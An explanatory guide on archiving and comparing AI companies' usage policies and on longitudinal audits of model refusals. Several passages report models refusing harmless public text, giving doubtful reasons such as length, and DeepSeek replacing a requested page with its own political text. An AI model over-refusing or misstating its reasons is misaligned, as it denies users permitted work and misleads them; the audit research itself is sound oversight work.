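A company's policy can differ by country on the same day. Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026), a collection of short analyses by contributors, describes a January 2026 change to the social network X's rules that contributors detected only in the United Kingdom. TikTok had used global terms with a few local paragraphs, but that same month it created a separate version for the United States.

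AI companies also publish regional editions. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek calls itself "DSeek" in the UK edition of its terms for developers, *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), and "DeepSeek" in the US edition. Someone who compared a UK copy from one month with a US copy from the next could wrongly conclude that the company had changed its name. The UK edition gives both a release date, 22 April 2026, and an effective date, 29 April, a practice other companies could usefully copy.

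Since July 2025, Open Terms Archive has tracked the largest platforms and search engines from servers in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, which makes regional differences visible. Its generative AI collections don't have parallel sets of documents from different countries. For the wider collection, it fetched "European Union" documents from London, outside the EU, until December 2025, and from Dublin after that. If the last London version of a policy differs from the first Dublin version, the company may have revised the policy, or it may have served different versions to the two countries.

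When a company moves a policy to a new address, the history there may begin on the day of the move, making the policy look newer than it is. Open Terms Archive deals with this by keeping the old declaration and noting the last snapshot for which it was valid. In the Wayback Machine, the researcher has to find the old address, often from links in blog posts from that time or in other captures of the company's site. Searching for old titles also helps, since a search for "usage policies" could miss the versions that OpenAI called "guidelines".

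### Saving and citing a snapshot

All these methods depend on someone having saved the page at the right time. A researcher who expects to need a policy later should save it on a schedule, preferably daily, and also when a company announces a revision. The researcher should also save the changelog, the help article and the linked previous version, since companies can alter those too. Each time, the researcher should save both the raw page and a PDF, and ask the Wayback Machine for a capture so that an independent organisation also holds a copy. The computer should always connect from the same country with the same language setting. Someone should also check the files occasionally, because some may contain an "access denied" page instead of the policy.

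A snapshot is of limited use without a record of its origin. For the October 2025 printout, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Address | OpenAI's usage policies page, from the foot of the printout |
| Source of the copy | PDF on Databricks' documentation site, with its own address and the date of download |
| Capture time | 3 October 2025, 4:13 p.m., time zone unknown |
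| Publication date | Unknown, but no later than the capture |
| Effective date | 29 October 2025 |
| Region | Unknown |
| Language | English (United States) |
| File hash | SHA-256 value of the downloaded PDF |

The language label shows the page's language but not the reader's country, so the region stays unknown. For new snapshots, the capture time should be in UTC. The publication date, the effective date and the date a tracker noticed a change each need their own field. For instance, ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* (2026) lists Anthropic's latest revision under 9 October 2026, a day after Anthropic published it.

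A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different one. If a colleague calculates the same code a year later, the file has not changed. The hash does not prove that the company published the text, because a forged PDF can be hashed too. Different hashes also do not prove that a policy changed, because two printouts made a minute apart will differ in the time at the foot of the page. It therefore helps to hash both the original file and the cleaned text.

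ConductAtlas includes several of these details in its citations. Its *Provision record* (2026) for a DeepSeek licence gives the capture time to the second in UTC, a shortened SHA-256 hash, a record number and the date of access. However, the service is of little use for older versions. ConductAtlas (2026) says it began monitoring OpenAI's policy only on 11 May 2026.

For a single document, the Platform Governance Archive recommends citing the platform name, version date, policy name, archive and a direct link. "Version date" is ambiguous for an AI company's policy, so a careful writer specifies which date they mean. The citation for the printout would then be "OpenAI. (Effective 29 October 2025; captured 3 October 2025). Usage policies. Copy held by Databricks", followed by the address of the file.

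## Comparing two versions of a policy

A researcher who has two dated copies of a policy can run a diff program, which shows within seconds what the company added, removed or reworded. Deciding which differences matter takes longer, because many of them come from the web page around the policy.

### False alarms

The commercial tracker ConductAtlas (2026) logged five changes to OpenAI's usage policy between May and July 2026, and none of them altered a rule. On 23 May, it recorded new names in the page's language menu. The list of languages disappeared on 25 June, and on 29 June ConductAtlas recorded that language options had appeared at the top of the page. It logged another change to the menu and the header on 29 July.

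The reference site Longterm Wiki has a copy of OpenAI's policy page, titled *OpenAI Usage Policies*. In that copy, dozens of language names, from Arabic to Chinese, come before the effective date and the first line of the policy. A tracker can mistake these names for policy text.

In its entry for 26 July, ConductAtlas counted "2 sentences modified" and labelled this a change to acceptable use, but wrote in its summary that the text was identical before and after. The two versions still had different hashes. That day it also logged changes to three other OpenAI documents and found no new wording in those either. The cause was probably something the four documents shared, such as the design of OpenAI's site or the tracker's own software.

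On 6 March, ConductAtlas (2026) similarly flagged Anthropic's policy because a subtitle had disappeared from the header. The tracker rated all these changes as low in severity and recorded that the rules were the same, so its records would mislead only someone who counted them without reading them.

Automatic summaries can also misdescribe a real revision. The summary on ConductAtlas's page about Anthropic's November 2026 policy is labeled as generated by a model and not read by any person. It presents the ban on developing weapons as new, although Anthropic's June 2024 policy already had one. It also says that Anthropic's penalties now include throttling (slowing a customer's access), but the old wording that the page quotes a few lines earlier already contains the word "throttle". The new penalties were warnings and limits.

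### Making a clean diff

Researchers can avoid most false alarms by first deleting menus, footers and page numbers from both copies, making quotation marks and spacing uniform, and putting each sentence or list item on its own line. A word processor's "compare" function is good enough for a single pair of documents. Git, a program that software developers use to track changes in code, can mark differences word by word and is better for a long series of versions.

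Extracting text from a PDF can put words out of order and create false differences between versions. In the October 2025 printout of OpenAI's policy, the extracted text reads "We policies with privacy safeguards in place". The words "monitor and enforce" were a link, and the extraction put them further down the page. Someone who carelessly compared this text with the web version would think that OpenAI had once left out its statement about monitoring and later added it.

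A typical diff program finds the longest series of lines that appear in the same order in both texts and marks everything else as removed or added. If a company moves a clause, the program therefore reports a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned fake reviews in its section on fraud. The November 2026 version bans them in a new section on deceptive campaigns. Someone who compared only the fraud sections would conclude that Anthropic now allowed fake reviews. Before recording a deletion, it is worth searching the whole new document, and the documents it links to, for the clause's most distinctive words.

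### Five kinds of change

Each remaining difference belongs to one of five kinds.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | The rules stay the same and only their presentation or phrasing changes | Anthropic dropped a subtitle in March 2026 |
| Clarified | The new text spells out something the old text already covered | Anthropic's 2024 ban on violating a network's "availability" now names denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system |
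| Stricter | The company bans or adds conditions to something it used to allow | OpenAI now requires approval for law enforcement uses |
| Looser | The company allows something it used to ban, or removes a condition | Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition now has an exception for medical and safety reasons |
| Moved | The details of a rule are now in another document | Anthropic's ban on giving access to people in "unsupported locations" now refers to its Supported Regions Policy |

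When a company moves a rule from its usage policy to another document, the researcher has to follow both, because the company can revise the second document without changing the usage policy. Anthropic updated its Supported Regions Policy along with its usage policy in October 2026. According to Cornelißen, the changes clarified which companies Anthropic excludes because of where they are based or who owns them. Companies can also move rules into a usage policy, as OpenAI did with its national security principles.

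The best way to classify a change between two versions is to imagine a specific use and check whether each version allows it. The answer may depend on the user, so one edited sentence can make the policy stricter for developers and looser for everyone else.

The hardest distinction is between "clarified" and "stricter". When a company calls a change a clarification, that is some evidence of how it read the old rule. But the company also has a reason to prefer that label, because customers object less to a restriction that supposedly always existed. If the old text could reasonably be read either way, the accurate entry is "clarified or stricter".

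### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

OpenAI restricted professional advice long before the restriction made headlines in 2025. An undated older copy of its policy prohibits "offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information". The Verge reported in November 2025 that the version in force until that October barred "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice without review by a qualified professional". That version also required people to disclose that AI had helped and that it had limitations.

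The October 2025 version prohibits "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with legal and medical advice as its examples, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The basic rule is the same, but several details changed:

- The professional must now have a licence, which is stricter than being qualified.
- "Appropriate involvement" is vaguer than "review" and might require less.
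- Financial advice is no longer named, so the clause covers it only where it requires a licence.
- The duty to disclose the use of AI is gone from the clause, which is looser.

Many readers interpreted the change as a new ban. On 3 November, the legal news service Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* (Kang, 2025) that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any legal or medical advice. CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, ran the headline *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*. The law firm KJK (2025) listed what "the ban includes", such as drafting legal documents for a specific case and recommending dosages, although neither appears in the clause. A commentary on the legal site Practice Source repeated "rumblings" that ChatGPT would direct its users to lawyers.

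Some of these accounts failed to mention that the clause restricts only tailored advice, and only when no licensed professional is appropriately involved. Others mistook a rule about what people may do with ChatGPT for a prediction of what ChatGPT would say.

OpenAI denied that anything had changed for users. Karan Singhal, who leads its work on health AI, wrote on X that the claim was "not true". *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*, a post by the software vendor remio, quotes the company as saying that "model behavior remains unchanged" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. The post is nevertheless subtitled "Why ChatGPT No Longer Gives Professional Advice". It also says that the old policy only advised against such uses, but the older copy plainly states that OpenAI did not allow them.

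The legal information site FindLaw correctly told readers that help with medical questions would continue. But it inferred a stricter approach from the introduction, where OpenAI had replaced a line about users' "flexibility to use our services as you see fit" with one about setting "a reasonable bar". That change is weak evidence, because the introduction imposes no specific duty and OpenAI still promises in the new version to maximise users' control.

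The comparison therefore refutes the claim that OpenAI introduced a ban on professional advice in October 2025. It cannot confirm the company's statement about the model's behaviour, because that would require testing the model repeatedly. It also leaves unclear whether the clause covered people who asked ChatGPT about their own legal problems. OpenAI's changelog does not mention the clause.

In November 2026 OpenAI reworded the clause to cover people "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice of this kind. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to write advice for a neighbour facing eviction. This arguably counted as providing tailored legal advice under the 2025 wording, but the 2026 clause doesn't cover it, because the helper has neither built nor offered a tool. For this person the change loosens the rule, or clarifies it if OpenAI never meant to cover such cases. A start-up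 that sells a legal chatbot still needs a licensed professional, and OpenAI now also forbids the start-up to "state or imply" that the AI holds professional credentials. The older ban on deceit and impersonation probably already covered most such claims, so this change counts as "clarified or stricter".

OpenAI's summary of the 2026 revision mentions clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses" but not licensed advice. A customer who relied on the summary could easily miss that the clause on licensed advice had been rewritten for a different group of people.

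### The military clause of January 2024

Before 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, with examples including weapons development and "military and warfare". The rewrite of that date removed the words "military and warfare" and banned using the service to harm oneself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example.

Sam Biddle reported the deletion two days later in The Intercept article *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). He showed it by comparing the new page with the earlier text, which web archives had preserved. Anyone could repeat the comparison without a leak or OpenAI's cooperation.

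OpenAI explained the change in two ways. Its spokesman Niko Felix first presented the edit as a simplification, telling The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that "don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He said the ban on weapons, injury and destruction of property also applied to the military, but would not say whether the new wording ruled out all military use.

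Within days, OpenAI gave other news outlets a different reason. It said that some national security uses fit its mission and that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at Davos that the company had had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" use.

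Makanju's description shows that the change loosened the policy, even though the ban on weapons remained. The old clause would have barred an army from using ChatGPT to summarise maintenance manuals, and the new text had no equivalent. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whom The Intercept consulted, also saw a clear difference. She said the old version ruled out military uses by name, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, and much military activity is lawful.

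Readers cannot tell from the two texts whether any armed force was using ChatGPT, whether OpenAI had ever enforced the old ban, or how it would treat work that supports combat indirectly, such as analysing intelligence. They also cannot tell whether a military contract motivated the edit. OpenAI's changelog entry does not mention the deletion.

The choice of versions also affects what a comparison shows. By October 2025 the policy prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". Someone who compared only the 2023 and October 2025 texts would see that an approval requirement had replaced a ban but would miss the January 2024 deletion that caused the controversy.

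### Anthropic's rules on politics

Testing four uses against each version makes Anthropic's political rules easier to classify. The answers for 2025 are based on the company's announcement that August and the policy wording that Rijo quotes.

| Did the policy allow this? | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet that openly supports a candidate | No | Yes | Yes |
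| An honest letter lobbying a legislator about a bill | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appeals tailored to individual voters using personal data | No | No | Yes, within limits |
| Messages from a fake grassroots group | No | No | No |

The 2024 version banned advocacy for any "political candidate, party, issue or position", as well as lobbying. In its May 2024 announcement, Anthropic called this a clearer definition of activities it had "consistently prohibited". Readers can confirm that only by checking the September 2023 text. The 2025 change plainly loosened the rules, and Anthropic described it that way.

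As Rijo and Cornelißen both reported, the 2026 version loosened the rules on targeting by dropping the 2025 ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Yet Shanklin (2026) wrote in the Engadget article *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* that the company was "tightening its election policy" before the US midterm elections. At most, "tightening" describes the detailed clauses on fake candidates and undisclosed synthetic media.

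Anthropic's current policy still forbids some forms of targeting after the deletion. It bans tracking people's online activities without their consent and using biometric data to infer their political opinions. A campaign could apparently use Claude to adapt letters to the interests its supporters had listed on a sign-up form, but not to monitor their social media accounts to find out more. The policy does not address cases between these two, such as using a voter file bought from a data broker.

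Anthropic's October 2026 announcement drew attention to this part of the policy under the heading "Refocusing our elections section". The word "refocusing" doesn't indicate whether the rules became stricter or looser, which may be one reason journalists described the same revision in opposite terms.

### Anthropic's rules on high-risk advice

In 2024 Anthropic announced new requirements for seven high-risk areas: review by a qualified professional, and disclosure that an organisation was using Anthropic's services.

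Anthropic's August 2025 announcement described the limit to consumer-facing outputs as a clarification. That is partly accurate, because the 2024 text already required human review only for material for consumers or the public and for decisions about an individual. But the 2024 text did not limit disclosure in this way, so the change loosened the disclosure requirement.

The 2025 announcement also left it unclear whether an employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants, but never shows them the ranking, still needed human review. The 2024 text required it because this was a decision about an individual. An internal ranking is hard to call "consumer-facing", so a reader of the announcement might conclude that the requirement had lapsed. The 2026 policy removes the doubt by naming "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates".

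Rijo counts seven broad categories in the 2025 version and 11 high-risk areas in the 2026 version. Most of the increase comes from splitting old categories, so the higher count overstates how much stricter the policy became. Anthropic split the 2024 list's law category into advice and adjudication, healthcare into medical advice and access to care, and finance into investment or tax advice and credit. It also separated employment from housing. These four splits bring the total from seven to 11. Anthropic then added public benefits and removed journalism, which left the total unchanged.

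Removing journalism loosened the policy for publishers that generate articles automatically, although the bans on disinformation and fake news outlets still apply to them. The introduction to Anthropic's announcement mentions clearer requirements in "areas like health and finance" but does not mention journalism.

Human review and disclosure remain the two main duties for advice and decisions in Anthropic's current policy, but both are looser than in the 2024 text. An insurer may now pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law permits, while the 2024 text had no exception for favourable decisions. Users also need not name Anthropic or Claude when they disclose the use of AI. Cornelißen reports Anthropic's position that the duties themselves did not change in 2026. Comparing the 2024 and 2026 versions cannot show which revision introduced the two changes.

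The clearest new requirements apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and the equipment must enforce its own safety limits independently of the model. The 2024 policy had no such section. Anthropic's announcement described these controls as an addition, so the summary and the policy text both show that the policy became stricter here.

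## Testing whether refusals have changed

Researchers can often recover an old usage policy, because the company published one text for everyone and an archive only had to save one copy. But a model's past answers are mostly unavailable. The model writes each answer when someone asks, so if nobody asked a particular question last March, no answer from that month exists. If somebody did ask, the answer is probably in a private account.

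Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, name four properties of AI models that make their behaviour hard to study afterwards. Models are dynamic, because their answers vary at random and companies change the models. They are ephemeral, since an AI answer at the top of a search page disappears when the user closes the page. They are embedded in larger systems of filters and other software, and they are personalised, because many chatbots now remember facts about each user. Metaxa and Engler conclude that researchers need longitudinal audits, which put the same prompts to a model at regular intervals and record how the responses change. Metaxa helped to build such a system, so the article is partly a case for funding this kind of work. Its central point is still correct, because researchers can't go back and collect answers that nobody recorded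 at the time.

A company may keep an old version of a model available to developers for a while, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model can run it again years later. Public collections of chats also preserve some old answers. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to study 15 models. These collections contain only the questions that people happened to ask. In them, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, and every test has to allow for this inconsistency.

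### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early comparison of this kind. OpenAI was then offering developers both the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions and the June version answered 5%, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. The average length of GPT-4's responses fell from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it had largely stopped explaining its refusals.

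"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering but changed 27% of its opinions. When each version of GPT-3.5 was run twice on the same questions, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of them and the June version's on 7.0%, so chance could not account for the 27% change. Both models are long obsolete, but every later audit also needs to measure how much answers vary between identical runs.

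### How AI Watchman works

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that automates the process. In the summer of 2025, the system tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and DeepSeek's chatbot in English and Chinese. It used their APIs, which let developers' software send requests to a model. It also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that developers can use on its own.

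The prompts cover 421 topics. Of these, 401 come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the other 20 are subjects that scholars had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each topic, Dai and colleagues collected up to ten relevant Wikipedia pages, 3,121 in all. They used a fixed revision of each page so that later edits could not alter the test, and machine-translated the pages into Chinese.

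AI Watchman sends each chatbot the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page, and sends the moderation endpoint only the text. A round of chatbot tests takes about ten days, so AI Watchman starts a new one every two weeks. It tests the endpoint weekly.

Asking a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia page is a useful test because the right response is clear. The text is also harmless and already public, so nearly every refusal is an over-refusal. But the results are evidence only about this task, which few people ask a chatbot to do. A model that won't repeat the page on abortion may still answer questions about abortion.

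Dai and colleagues read the beginning of each model's first-round responses and listed the phrases the model used to decline, such as "I'm sorry, but" or "I can't repeat". AI Watchman counts any response containing a listed phrase as a refusal, and it also counts certain error codes. GPT-5 sometimes returned error 400 with the message "Invalid prompt", and DeepSeek returned the same code with "Content Exists Risk". DeepSeek tended to return the error instead of an apology when asked in Chinese.

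| System | Average refusal rate | Category it refused most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | Politics and government |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | Sensitive topics in China |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | Sensitive topics in China |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | Sensitive topics in China |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | US political figures |

Results vary widely by topic, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Of the texts the endpoint flagged, it flagged 81.5% for violence, including pages about television police dramas.

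The models gave four main reasons for refusing: the length of the text, content policy, unverified information and legal risk. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page "Weinstein effect" because its allegations "could be defamatory". GPT-4.1 mostly objected to length, citing it in 103 of the 166 refusals in its first round. From 15 August 2025, AI Watchman therefore answered each length refusal by sending only the first 19,000 characters, roughly the median page length, and counted a refusal only if the model declined again. Even so, length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. It is doubtful that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 called the page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long but repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases.

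### The rises on Israel and abortion

On 18 August 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages in the topic "Israel Global Image". By 1 September it refused 60%. Dai and colleagues noted that ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news and suggested that OpenAI might have responded to outside pressure. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise, so any such change would have affected only GPT-4.1.

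The baseline for this comparison is weak because the round of 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 items in a full round. An item is a page listed under a topic, and some pages appear under several topics. If half of the Israel pages were missing that day, the 20% refusal rate was one page out of five. GPT-4.1's refusal rate over all topics also rose, from 3.58% in that round to 4.85% on 26 August. But if GPT-4.1 refused 7.8% of the 1,124 missing items, adding them back would explain the entire increase.

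A partial round of testing can be misleading, as DeepSeek's results show. Its refusal rate in English rose from 2.54% on 14 August to 4.66% on 29 August, while the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. The later round covered only 1,480 items, so a fair comparison uses only the items tested in both rounds.

The new handling of long texts also complicates comparisons, since it began three days before the Israel baseline. Both Israel figures should reflect the new rule, but a round takes about ten days, so the round dated 18 August probably began under the old one, and it is unclear whether all of its results were treated the same way. Comparisons with July are even less reliable, because cutting a page to 19,000 characters can remove the passage a model objected to or turn a refusal over length into an answer.

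Around 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%. The increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5's stated reasons were "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical dosages. The next week, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private individuals sue people who distribute abortion pills. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection, because OpenAI had announced no change.

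According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later. That counts against the political explanation for GPT-5, since a company that tightened its rules because of the Texas bill would have had little reason to relax them just after the bill passed. Random variation or a temporary technical change seems more likely.

### What ten pages can show

In a topic with ten pages, a rise in refusals from 0% to 20% is a change of two pages. The best way to judge such a rise is to compare each page's earlier and later results and count only the pages that changed. If the model's behaviour is the same as before, a changed page is as likely to have gone from refused to answered as from answered to refused. Two changed pages would therefore go in the same direction half the time, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the model's behaviour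 hasn't changed, is 0.5.

If *n* pages flip, all in the same direction, the exact form of McNemar's test gives p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| Pages that flip, all in one direction | p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

Refusals on the Israel topic rose from 20% to 60%. If the topic had ten pages in both rounds, and four became refusals while none stopped being refusals, p is 0.125. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, which would take at least six new refusals among the ten pages and no reversals. A large percentage change in a small topic is therefore compatible with chance. In a topic with 50 pages, a smaller rise from 4% to 20% would mean eight new refusals if there were no reversals, and p would be 0.008.

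Someone who tests 421 topics with a threshold of 0.05 should expect up to 21 false alarms when nothing has changed, and anyone who reports the most striking rise is likely to pick one of them. Flips are also common. For 173 of the 3,121 pages, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes repeated the page over the monitoring period. The coin-toss calculation assumes that each page flips independently, but a fault that affects one batch of requests could produce several flips at once.

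Chen and colleagues asked enough questions to show that the change in GPT-4 was unlikely to be chance. They reported only totals, which don't show how many individual questions changed but do limit the possibilities. If GPT-4 had also answered all five of its June questions in March, 16 questions changed from answers to refusals and none changed the other way, which gives a p of 0.00003. In the least favourable case, 21 changed to refusals and five to answers, and p is still only 0.0025. GPT-3.5's rise in answers, from 2% to 8%, is less certain, with p between 0.03 and 0.11.

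*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a well-designed paired comparison that put the same 141 questions about protein design to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three trials changed from answer to refusal and three from refusal to answer. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed from answer to refusal and one changed the other way. A third of the questions concerned ordinary human proteins, and refusals on those rose from 33.3% to 76.6%.

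Five trials of the same question tend to agree, so those 112 trials are not independent. It is safer to count each question once, by its majority result. Counted this way, 23 questions went from answered to refused and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about one in four million. Anthropic's system had clearly become stricter on these questions.

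### What a hundred reruns add

AI Watchman normally sends each page once per round, and a single run can be misleading. For *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced different decisions in different runs. A single run of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result 92.5% of the time. Even at temperature zero, where the output should barely vary, the decision changed between runs for 5% to 12% of the prompts.

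Responses to requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. AI Watchman's prompt also asks a model to reproduce a text, and the GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they declined, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying. AI Watchman's results may therefore change between runs more often than those of an audit that asks ordinary questions. The large models that companies host may be more consistent than the four that Larsen tested, but an auditor would have to measure this.

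For part of the abortion episode, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 each of four pages 100 times. The confidence intervals here use Wilson's method, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%.

| Page | Open refusals in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 | 96% to 100% |
| Abortion | 88 | 80% to 93% |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 | 66% to 82% |
| Skilled worker (unrelated control) | 0 | 0% to 4% |

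GPT-4.1 openly refused the "Abortion" page in 88 of 100 runs. In the other 12, it neither repeated the page nor openly refused. The 88 refusals show that its original refusal was not due to chance and that, at that time, it openly refused the page at least four times in five. The control page shows that GPT-4.1 was not refusing everything.

But these reruns cover only September, and detecting a change takes two measurements. Suppose the researchers had also run "Abortion" 100 times in early August. If GPT-4.1 had refused it 80 times then, the difference from 88 could easily be chance (p > 0.1). If it had refused 20 times, the change would be clear. Nobody made those August runs, and it is too late to make them now. An auditor should therefore run at least some prompts many times at the start, before anything seems to have changed.

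The page "Anti-abortion movements" provides indirect evidence. GPT-4.1 had not refused it in the regular rounds. If the model's refusal rate for this page had been 75% all along, the chance of seeing no refusal would have been 25% in one round, but only 1.6% in three rounds in a row. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion probably increased, which is reasonable for GPT-4.1. The evidence of an increase for GPT-5 still depends on single runs of two pages, and the increase in refusals about Israel has not been checked with reruns.

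Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. That is enough to distinguish pages a model nearly always refuses from pages it almost never refuses, but too few to detect a moderate shift on a single page. Ten refusals in 20 runs, for example, are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Adding more prompts usually helps more than adding repeats, because even 100 reruns of one page provide little information about the rest of the topic.

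Cost limits how often an audit can run and how many times it can repeat each test. One AI Watchman round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds for a year, including DeepSeek, would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and repeating every test 20 times would raise that above $220,000. A smaller audit of 100 pages with 20 repeats each would cost about $30 at the GPT-4.1 price, and short questions would cost far less than whole encyclopedia pages.

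### How a detector can report a false fall

A detector that searches for phrases measures how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 100 out of 1,000 harmless prompts in both spring and autumn. In spring, 90 of the refusals contain "I'm sorry", so the detector reports a rate of 9%. By autumn, the company has trained the model to apologise less, and only 40 of the refusals contain the phrase. The detector reports 4%, even though the model refuses just as often as before.

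In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April, it answered the same request with its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A refusal-phrase detector would record a refusal in February and an answer in April, although the user did not get the page either time.

AI Watchman has this problem because it leaves such disguised refusals out of its rates. GPT-5 often offered a summary or an edited version, or began to repeat a page and stopped partway. Detecting its refusals also required an almost entirely new list of phrases. The drop in the refusal rate from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 therefore confirms OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 openly refuses less, but the rate at which users received the full text may have risen by less. Searches can also miss refusals because of punctuation. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe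 misses the same word with a curly one, which is apparently why some phrases appear twice in the list for GPT-4.1.

Phrase detectors can work well while a model's style stays the same. Weidener and colleagues compared theirs with a panel of three AI judges on 150 responses, and the two methods agreed on 97.3% of them. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase detector missed. Such errors become more common as models decline more gently.

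The two AI judges that Larsen used agreed on 89.1% of the labels. The share of prompts that flipped on Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. A team that changed judges halfway through an audit could mistake the difference between judges for a change in the model.

The definition of a refusal can matter more than the detector. Across the RefusalBench data, 30.2% of responses declined or dodged the task. Adding empty and off-topic responses raises the figure to 31.5%, and adding partial answers raises it to 47.3%. An audit that records only "refused" or "answered" must count a safe completion as one or the other. A better audit records at least three outcomes: full answer, partial answer and no answer.

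An auditor can catch a false fall in the refusal rate by having people read a random sample of responses from every round, including those the detector classified as answers. In the autumn round of the invented example, the detector classifies 960 responses as answers, but 60 of them are refusals. A random sample of 100 would contain about six of these missed refusals, enough to reveal the problem. The auditor can then improve the detector and rerun it on the saved responses from every round, but only if the audit kept the full text of each response as well as its label.

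### Apps, APIs and silent updates

Most audits use an API because software can send thousands of requests through it. But most people use an app, which may add a system prompt, memories of earlier conversations and further filters. The app may therefore refuse a request that the API answers, or vice versa.

Dai and colleagues tried to approximate ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the moderation endpoint or the GPT model declined it. They used GPT-4.1 for July 2025 and GPT-5 from August. Their chart shows a clear fall in refusals, but much of the fall comes from the change of model. The approximation also leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and the user's stored memories.

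System prompts can have a large effect on refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on a sample of their questions. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

The steadiness of Claude's rates may be a sign of a filter. 99.8% of Claude's refusals received the same label for their stated reason, and Weidener and colleagues took this to mean that a filter was issuing a few standard messages. They therefore describe their results as a property of Anthropic's whole service and make no claim about the model alone, a limit that applies to any test from outside.

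Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Many offer developers a fixed version, but users cannot check that it stays fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a deployed model may change, including further training, a new system prompt and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X, three times. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

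*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Before a model produces each word or word fragment, it gives every candidate a probability, and some APIs report the highest of these. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and watched for shifts in the probabilities for the first word or fragment of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, watching one model this way costs about 14 cents a year.

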